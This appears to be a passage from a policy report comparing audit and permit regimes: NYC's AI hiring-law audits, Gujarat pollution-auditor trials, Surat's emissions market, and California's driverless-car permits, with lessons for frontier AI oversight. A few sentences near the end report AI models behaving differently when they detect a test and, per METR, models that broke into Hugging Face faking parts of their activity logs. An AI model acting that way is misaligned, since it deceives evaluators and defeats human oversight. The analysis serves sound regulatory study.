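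A good ratio can also be misleading. DCWP lets employers pool their data for an audit even if they hire for different kinds of job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for engineering jobs, and another 100 of each apply for clerical jobs. The tool advances 50 men and 20 women in engineering, and 20 men and 50 women in clerical work. Each job has a ratio of 0.4, but the pooled ratio is 1.0 because the tool advanced 70 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study showing that tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

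### What researchers found on employers' websites

A few months after enforcement began, researchers from Cornell University, the research institute Data & Society and elsewhere checked whether employers were publishing audit reports and notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, helped slightly by employers who replied to later emails. Only 11 employers had published both.

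The study cannot show how many employers broke the law, so it does not support a violation rate of about 95%. Some employers may not use such software at all, and 124 of them had no job open in the city at the time. Others may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the definition excluded their tools. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that arrive by email. Still other employers may have broken the law because they were unaware of it, or because they paid for an audit and hid the result. An outsider can't tell these cases apart without knowing how much weight a manager gives to a score. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this condition, in which they can count the employers that demonstrably comply but not those that break the law.

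When the team wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Another employer had published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its software.

The published results look good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with the law, many of them auditors. But according to *Null Compliance*, which draws on the same interviews, some auditors said that many of the tools on sale, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

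A published impact ratio of 0.6 gives ready evidence to a rejected applicant's lawyer or to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination. An employer with a bad audit may therefore prefer to risk the city's fine than publish the result. If so, the public reports make hiring software in New York look fairer than it is.

### What the state's auditors found

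The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

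These were potential breaches that no tribunal had ruled on, and one company could account for several. They concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. But Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city took the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits. The review therefore missed employers that had published nothing, where one would expect the worst breaches.

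DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 line to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One operator told a caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, told the City Council that the department had not received many complaints. She also said that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new money for this work, and would take an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Her point about money is fair, since the council gave a consumer agency a technical job without the staff to do it. But the small number of complaints doesn't show that employers are complying, because DCWP's guide asks people to name the tool and describe the suspected violation,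 and an applicant who never received a notice may not know that a tool was used.

Sources disagree about whether the department had to wait for complaints before investigating. *Null Compliance* says the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found it could do so but rarely did. The text of the law supports the Comptroller's reading, since it lets the city's lawyers go to court over a violation and does not mention complaints.

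The Comptroller found that DCWP also had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had broken the law.

### What the city has changed

DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread breaches, but it accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to clarify its instructions for complaints, improve training and tracking, get help from the technology office, and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools, which matters because an inspector can't learn from a website how a manager uses a score.

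The department refused to set up a process for finding breaches without relying on complaints, to study why it receives so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential breaches the Comptroller had found. The biggest gap in enforcement therefore remained, because an employer that published no audit and sent no notices would still be unlikely to hear from the city. Timko and Schmidt still expect more structured enforcement, but their firm sells bias audits and would benefit from it.

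The department has since come under a new commissioner, Mayor Zohran Mamdani's appointee Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and its priorities include algorithmic decision-making, personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Investigators will therefore have to divide their time between hiring tools and other issues. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, which could make the earlier refusals less important.

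The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also calls for a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used in hiring, affect employees. But neither the study nor the larger budget changes which tools need an audit.

### Definition, detection or fines

The results may be weak because the definition excludes too many tools, the city catches too few breaches, or the fines are too small to matter. There is good evidence for the first two explanations but little for the third.

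Groves and colleagues conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. The emails from employers support this, though only 26 replied, and companies have an interest in saying that the law doesn't apply to them. A narrow definition may also lead employers that want to avoid the audit to give more weight to human judgement. This would help applicants only if the people are less biased than the software, and the law doesn't require employers to publish the same figures for human decisions.

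The Comptroller's review is the best evidence that the city missed most problems. The city found one problem in documents where other reviewers found at least 17. It was probably even less likely to catch a company that published nothing.

The fines are harder to judge because the city has seldom taken action, but they are not trivial. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum for a year of daily violations at $547,500, and the minimum works out at about $182,000. If an audit cost an illustrative $20,000, the expected fine, pF, would exceed the saving from skipping it once the city penalised about 11% of employers that did so for a year at the lowest fines, or about 4% at the highest. The total could be much larger because failing to notify a candidate is a separate violation. If a court counted every applicant, an employer that left 1,000 people uninformed could owe about $1.5 million.

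Small fines are a better explanation for the missing bad results. An employer that expects a published ratio of 0.6 to cost it $1 million in lawsuits would rather pay even the maximum daily fines. *Null Compliance* argues that such lawsuits can cost much more than the city's fines, but the one settlement it cites, over software that automatically rejected older applicants, was for $365,000. An employer could also avoid both the fines and the lawsuits by giving up the software, so higher fines would matter most for employers that have a bad result and strongly want to keep using it.

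The definition and the low rate of detection also make each other worse. To prove that an employer needed an audit, an inspector has to show how its managers weigh a score against other factors, and managers can change the weights or describe them differently. *Null Compliance* proposes covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An inspector could then tell from the software whether the law covers it, and p would rise without more staff.

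With that change and regular inspections, more employers would publish audits, but an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.6 could still keep using it. *Null Compliance* therefore suggests a minimum ratio, even a blunt and somewhat arbitrary one. If the city set a minimum, it would have to stop employers from pooling unlike jobs to reach it, and would have to decide how to treat groups as small as the 12 women in DCWP's example. It would also need to trust the auditors' figures more than it does now, since an employer would lose its software if the auditor it hired reported a ratio below the minimum.

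## An experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

In most audit schemes, including New York's and the one Illinois will start in 2028, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who wants more work then has a reason to write what the client wants to read. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from a randomised trial of 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) conducted the trial with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, over the audit years 2009 and 2010, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

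### How the usual system rewarded false reports

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because inspections had not kept pollution within the legal limits. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a yearly report to the plant and the board.

The rules already included safeguards against collusion. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

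But plants could still shop around for an auditor. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800, for travel, sampling and laboratory work. Plants under the usual system reported paying about 24,000 rupees. If a plant and its auditor had agreed on the result beforehand, sampling wasted money, so auditors who skipped it could offer the lowest price as well as the most favourable report.

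The board considered the audit reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board did not follow up on them.

### Four changes at once

The researchers left 240 plants under the usual system and put 233, chosen at random, under a new one. It differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
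2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

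Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also took repeat measurements at some plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported roughly 85% of readings as within the legal limit, while the engineers found that only 56% were. About 29% of readings were therefore falsely reported as compliant, compared with about 5% under the new system.

The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. For particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler's chimney, 73% of the auditors' readings under the usual system were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the engineers' readings were in that range, and 59% were above the limit. Auditors who made up readings presumably wanted them to pass without looking suspiciously low.

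Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants they had been randomly assigned to. This suggests that an audit scheme can make existing auditors more honest by giving them better incentives, without having to find better people.

Pollution was also lower at the plants under the new system. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group's level. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread.) J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The size of this reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, though the researchers think those readings were genuine.

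The fall was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. This fits how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. In the terms used for developers A and B, honest audits raised p, the chance of detection, for every plant, but the penalty F was large only for the worst polluters.

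The new system also did not significantly change how many plants avoided audits altogether. In each year, between a quarter and a third of the plants in the trial filed no report. Some had closed, and others disputed that the rule applied to them, as New York employers did with the hiring law.

### Which change mattered most

Duflo and colleagues cannot tell which of the four changes had the largest effect, because every plant under the new system got all of them. With only 473 plants, they could not have expected a clear answer from testing each change separately.

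The changes also depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some repeat measurements. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or hand it back to the client. If auditors were assigned at random but their fee didn't cover the laboratory costs, they would still have a reason not to take samples.

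There is some weaker evidence about the individual changes. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, though something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the usual system after engineers had recently repeated their readings there, which suggests that the prospect of a check has some effect by itself. But a legislature that copied only the cheapest of the four changes could not count on the same result.

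Regulators have adopted at least the first change, random assignment. According to J-PAL, Gujarat introduced software in 2015 that randomly assigns auditors to plants across the state. India issued national audit rules in August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that these rules also use random selection and bar auditors from projects where they have personal or financial ties. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in the rules on authority and transparency could still undermine auditors' credibility. It is also unclear how long the benefits last. The trial ran for two years, and the researchers say the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors they check.

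### Why more inspections achieved less

A regulator could instead send its own inspectors more often. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with the same board in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They doubled the inspection rate at some plants and chose the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

They attribute this to the extra inspectors going to the wrong places. When the board chose which plants to inspect, half of them got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, the only plants the board tends to punish severely. The audit trial hardly changed the share of readings within the limit either, but it reached the dirtiest plants, which accounted for most of the possible reduction in pollution.

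Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the board chose to make reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. That figure comes from simulations with a model fitted to the trial, so it is less certain than a direct comparison. They also found that the board had poor information about pollution, even though its choices were much better than random ones.

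Choosing auditors at random is therefore a good approach, because it prevents a company from picking a lenient one. Random selection is a poor way to decide which plants to inspect, though, because it ignores what the inspectors know. New York's consumer department has thousands of employers to watch, so it needs good information about which of them to visit. A regulator of frontier AI would oversee so few companies that it could visit them all.

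### Automatic fines in Surat

In both trials, officials decided whether and how to punish a violation. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a system in Surat, Gujarat, that fixed penalties in advance. The board required 318 large coal-burning plants to install monitors that continuously measured their particulate emissions. It then randomly assigned 162 plants to a market for pollution permits and kept the other 156 under the old rules.

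Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram of particulates. The board limited the total, gave plants 80% of the permits free, auctioned the rest and let plants trade them. Every plant in the market had to pay a deposit, usually 200,000 rupees. After each period of four to six weeks, the board compared a plant's emissions with its permits and deducted 200 rupees from the deposit for every kilogram not covered. Permits sold at auction for between 5 and 16 rupees, so the penalty was at least twelve times the price of a permit.

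Plants held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the market opened, only 66% of the same plants had met the old limit on the concentration of particulates. This comparison slightly favors the market, because a plant can comply by buying permits without cutting its emissions. Better evidence is that plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than plants under the old rules. Part of this difference came from the cap, which turned out to be stricter than the rules it replaced. Greenstone and colleagues also helped design the market and sat on the committee that supervised it.

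The monitors' near-perfect detection made no difference until it led to fines. In an earlier randomised trial, plants that installed the monitors polluted as much as plants that did not. The law allowed penalties only on the basis of samples taken in person, so the board could use the continuous data to decide where to send inspectors but not to punish anyone.

The board showed early on that it would enforce the rules. In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for only 1,456 and had not paid its deposit. The board ordered it to close and let it reopen two weeks later, after it paid the deposit and a fine of 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost.

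Some monitors also stopped sending readings, which factories blamed on their internet connections. The board decided to assume high emissions whenever readings were missing. Michael Greenstone, one of the researchers, told Think Global Health that "suddenly, everyone's monitors started working."

### How far this carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, but AI auditors will face the same conflict of interest they studied. Illinois will forbid developers to make an auditor's fee depend on the result, but an auditor can hope that a favourable report will lead to another contract. Gujarat also had formal safeguards, and they did not prevent the false reports.

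*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes several safeguards. Standard terms for audits come closest to addressing the problem in Gujarat, because they make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Disclosing a conflict of interest informs readers but leaves the auditor with the same reasons to please the client. A scheme like Gujarat's would go further by having developers pay into a common fund, an outside body assign the auditors, and a second team repeat part of their work.

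Random assignment needs many auditors, however. The trial's sample had 42 audit firms in the first year, but few organisations can examine a frontier model, and METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. An auditor would also need months to understand a developer's systems. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. These give auditor and client more time to grow close, which would make repeat checks more important.

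Those checks are harder for AI, because Gujarat's auditors were measuring physical quantities such as particulates, which were limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre of gas. Two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar results. Some questions about AI can be checked in the same way, since a second team can rerun a test on the same saved copy of a model or check whether its filters block a fixed list of requests. But Anthropic could not tell whether some of its models had crossed its own thresholds, even after a long laboratory trial. If two honest auditors can disagree about whether a model is safe enough, paying them to agree would reward them for guessing each other's answer.

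A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Factories in Gujarat could do something similar, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and a plant could switch on its cleaning equipment for the day. Unannounced visits and continuous monitors are good remedies for that, but they work less well on a model that detects a test from its content, whenever the test takes place.

An AI auditor would therefore need records of how a model behaves in ordinary use, including inside the company. Even these records might be misleading, since METR found that the models that broke into Hugging Face had faked parts of their activity logs. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from audits of limited duration to continuous verification meant to withstand deception. The higher levels would require far more access than most developers now give. The evaluators inside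 Anthropic and OpenAI are there only because the companies agreed to admit them.

Surat's rule on missing readings might be the easiest part to copy, because it does not require anyone to agree on how dangerous a model is. An authority could treat a withheld test result as a failure. A developer with real secrets could show them to the authority in confidence, and one that had skipped the test would gain nothing by staying silent. Under New York's hiring law, by contrast, silence is safer for an employer than a bad audit.

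This works only if failing an audit has consequences. An honest report in Illinois may lead to a fine, but nobody will be able to use it to keep a model off the market. In Gujarat, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off as a penalty at least once in the year before the audit trial, so the dirtiest plants had good reason to fear an honest report.

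## California's permits for driverless cars

In California, a company needs the state's permission to put a driverless car on a public road, and the state can withdraw it immediately. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars are safe enough for the roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses charter and limousine services, decides whether they may carry passengers.

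California requires permits for driverless cars starting at the testing stage, well before a company has a product to sell. SB 53, by contrast, let OpenAI decide how to test the models that broke into Hugging Face.

### From test driver to paying passenger

California approved its current rules in April 2026. A company that wants to run a driverless taxi service has to pass through four stages.

1. Testing with a driver. A trained employee or contractor sits at the wheel, ready to take over. According to the California DMV's testing rules, the company must first try the cars under controlled conditions that resemble the roads they will use. It must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages and submit a safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI began using for its models in 2026.
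2. Testing without a driver. The company must have driven 50,000 miles in self-driving mode with a test driver, throughout the area where it wants to operate. It hands over records of collisions, system failures and hard braking. Its remote staff must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.
3. Deployment. The company needs another 50,000 miles, this time without a driver, and a safety case that covers the car's hardware, software and operations. The DMV must approve a complete application once it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury.
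4. Paying passengers. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* lists pilot schemes, in which companies with testing permits may give free rides, and deployment schemes, in which they may charge. To charge for driverless rides, a company needs the DMV's deployment permit and a plan for protecting passengers from dangers such as a hostile person outside the car.

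The required 50,000 miles of testing can expose a terrible system but are too few to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. If human drivers in a city have four injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would cover 50,000 miles without one about four times in five. The permit decision therefore depends mostly on the safety case, which the company writes. The DMV may consult outside experts about it but doesn't have to.

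A deployment permit has no expiry date, but it covers only the roads, areas and conditions the DMV has approved. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to get further approval before it enters a new area, uses a new type of road such as a freeway, or raises its cars' top speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

The California DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before it suspends a permit. It can suspend one immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard, if the company has misrepresented safety information, or if a federal recall of the driving software is still open. The company can demand a hearing within 21 days, but the suspension stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also describes narrower restrictions, on fleet size, location,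 speed or weather.

When the DMV suspends or revokes a permit, the company automatically loses its CPUC authority too. It is less clear how the company gets that authority back. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposal by one of the CPUC's commissioners, would let staff restore it once the company shows it has fixed the problem.

Cities have much less power. A company has to notify them before deployment but doesn't need their consent. Local emergency officials can order cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. San Diego's transit agency protested an expansion by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, partly because stalled cars might block its trolley tracks. CPUC staff rejected the protest because road safety is the DMV's job and local control is a policy question for the commission (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter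 0004 and 0004-A*). San Diego officials renewed their demand for local control in November after an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

### Uber's move to Arizona

Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco on 14 December 2016. Each car had an employee at the wheel, but Uber had no testing permit, which would have cost $150. It argued that it didn't need one because the cars could not drive without a person watching them. The DMV disagreed, and a week later it revoked the registrations of all 16 cars.

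The company loaded the cars onto a truck and sent them to Arizona the next day. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had welcomed them with "open arms and wide open roads", and the state required no comparable permit.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The employee at the wheel was looking at a phone, and Uber had switched off the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car while the computer was driving.

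The board mainly blamed the employee's inattention but also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash.

California enforced its rule within a week, and the danger moved to people in another state, as the race argument predicts. But the permit might not have saved Herzberg, because a permit only protects people if its conditions address what goes wrong. Uber obtained one in March 2017 and resumed testing in San Francisco with two cars, so it could legally have run the same software in California with the same kind of inattentive employee. California did require reports of collisions and of the occasions when drivers had to take over, which might have revealed a pattern. Under today's rules, Uber would also have to explain its software's weaknesses in a safety case.

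Moving its tests was also unusually easy for Uber, because testing requires roads but no customers. Even so, the company returned to California within three months with the permit it had said it didn't need.

### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city, day and night. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

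On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, but its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and showed them a video. The DMV said it saw only the first impact and the stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the whole video but that internet problems may have interrupted it. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the dragging aloud, although many people at Cruise already knew about it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive them.

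On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver. Two days later it stopped its driverless operations in every other state, though none had ordered it to.

The fines came later and were small. Cruise paid $112,500 to the CPUC, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety agency for incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. The total, about $2.1 million, was less than Cruise lost on an average day in 2023. The suspension was a far bigger penalty because it shut down Cruise's only product in its most important market.

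GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company over eight years. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

The suspension started the crisis, but it doesn't by itself explain why GM gave up on Cruise. The DMV could have lifted it once Cruise fixed the problems, and GM invested another $850 million in the meantime. Cruise was free to keep driving in Texas and Arizona, and its decision to stop there suggests that lost trust did more damage than the suspension itself. Within months, its chief executive had resigned and it had laid off about a quarter of its staff. By late 2024, GM faced years of further losses to catch up with Waymo, which had kept its permits and continued to grow. GM probably gave up because of the cost, though it might have tolerated that cost for longer if Cruise had still been carrying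 passengers in San Francisco.

Cruise's case also shows a weakness in the permit system. An unlicensed car is easy to spot, but the DMV depended on Cruise's video to learn how a licensed one had behaved. In 2024 the CPUC adopted new requirements to report collisions and stopped vehicles, which Teslarati attributed to a robotaxi accident involving a pedestrian the previous autumn. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. These notices give the state a source of information other than the company.

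### The freeway bar on Waymo

The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the order. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo pointed out that the Highway 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries.

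In 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's entire driverless service, but it barred Waymo only from freeways. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, so the company can't keep using freeways by calling the trips tests. Waymo's city service continued, and the company provides more than half a million rides a week across the country. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

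Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's order did not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, but the same software drives the cars in all five areas. If a Waymo car had killed a road worker in Phoenix a week after California's warning, the company would have found it hard to defend continuing the rides there. This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped Waymo's freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

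Cruise and Waymo both voluntarily extended a California order to other states, whereas Uber had used another state to escape one. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but the companies' situations plausibly explain the difference. Uber was disputing whether it needed a permit at all, while Cruise and Waymo had large businesses that depended on the trust of regulators and passengers.

Waymo's recalls may give the DMV another reason to act. Carscoops reported on 30 November that the company had issued two safety recalls on the same day and did not yet have a fix for one of them. A software recall usually means sending an update to the whole fleet, which can take days. The DMV can immediately suspend cars affected by a recall of the driving system if no fix exists yet.

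Under the permits, such orders follow an established procedure. The federal government had no permit system, and so no such procedure, when it took Claude Fable 5 offline. Waymo knew in advance what could make it lose access to freeways, and it knows that to ask for that access back, it has to send the DMV data showing it has dealt with the problem.

### Tesla, and states with lighter rules

Tesla sells rides in the Bay Area under the name "Robotaxi", but Electrek (2026) reported in August that a person still sat in the driver's seat. Pat Tsen, a deputy executive director of the CPUC, said in March that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service". Tesla treats its software as driver assistance, with the human driver responsible for the car.

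This resembles Uber's argument of 2016, except that the state now accepts it. Tesla therefore doesn't have to drive 50,000 test miles or write a safety case before charging passengers for rides in cars that steer themselves. The human at the wheel is supposed to make up for the lack of these checks. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely requires them to intervene, and Uber's car also had a human at the wheel when it killed Herzberg.

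Tesla began giving rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat and nobody behind the wheel. Texas did not require a permit at the time. A law passed that year now requires state authorisation, which relies largely on the company's own statement that its cars meet the conditions. Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, has a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. In California, Zoox held a CPUC pilot permit in September 2026, under which rides must be free.

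Lighter rules did bring the technology to some places sooner. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 but could not charge for one in San Francisco until August 2023. Some of that gap is due to geography, since Phoenix has wide, straight roads and sunny weather. California's rules have not driven the industry away. Waymo built much of its business there, and Tesla and Zoox both want to expand in the state. Companies put up with the permits because San Francisco and Los Angeles are valuable markets, but they may not do the same for a smaller state that copied the rules.

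### How much safer the cars are

In November 2026, Fortune reported that Waymo had found its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June. If that is right, keeping the cars off the road also leads to injuries, because people are hurt in crashes that the cars would have avoided.

Waymo calculates its injury crash rate by counting every crash in which anyone reports an injury, whoever caused it, and dividing by the miles its cars drove with nobody at the wheel. Its researchers calculate the human rate from police crash records and traffic data for the same cities, giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They then raise the human rate because a federal estimate suggests that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to police.

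That last adjustment favours Waymo, but the result doesn't depend on it. Without it, the human crash rate would be 68% of the published one, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

Waymo's own staff wrote the main papers on the method, though at least one passed peer review, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. A 2024 study that Waymo co-wrote with the insurer Swiss Re used different evidence, liability claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to two liability claims for injuries, compared with 26 expected from human drivers. Because liability claims depend on fault, they answer the objection that a cautious driverless car might avoid blame while provoking others to crash into it.

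Independent researchers mostly accept that the cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but disagree about what that implies. The human average includes drunk drivers, speeding teenagers and people whose cars have worn brakes. Comparing the cars with a sober professional in a new car would be a harder test, and the relevant one for someone choosing between a Waymo and a taxi. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that even a good average is not enough, because a car can crash less often overall and still drive negligently or shift risk onto pedestrians.

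Deaths are too rare to show whether driverless cars are deadlier than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock, of RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's total mileage is just short of that, and its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in which a speeding driver hit an empty Waymo waiting in traffic. The Waymo was not to blame, but a few such deaths can greatly change the comparison.

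Injury figures also miss some failures. A car that blocks a fire engine, for example, may never appear in a crash report. In a filing with the CPUC, Tesla (2026) cited the power cut of 20 December 2025 that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco. Tesla competes with Waymo, but San Diego's transit agency raised the same event. Unlike a mistake by one human driver, a fault in shared software can affect thousands of cars on the same evening.

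### The price of waiting

Suppose again that human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. Driverless cars, with 82% fewer, would have 0.72. If a delay keeps ten million driverless miles off the road and people drive those miles themselves, it causes about 33 additional injury crashes. If only half of the driverless miles would have replaced human driving, because the rest are empty trips or carry passengers who would have taken a bus, the delay causes about 13. Either way, the people injured because of the delay will never know that a permit had anything to do with it. A regulator will hear much more about the victims of driverless cars, because they are easy to identify.

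How long the state takes therefore matters. Huneycutt's letter gives the dates of Waymo's four applications to the CPUC for driverless passenger service.

| What Waymo wanted to add | Applied | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless fares in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 Dec 2022 | 10 Aug 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 Jan 2024 | 1 Mar 2024 | 42 |
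| More of the Peninsula, and San José | 26 Mar 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | 28 Jan 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | 198 |

The last delay is the hardest to justify. The DMV had already approved the driving in November 2025. Waymo took 68 days to apply to the CPUC. The CPUC's staff then waited until May to ask how Waymo kept unaccompanied children out of the cars and what it did during major disruptions, and Waymo answered within two weeks. The questions were reasonable, especially after the power cut, but the staff could have asked them in February. *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the state notorious for slow permitting, and this delay gives that criticism some support.

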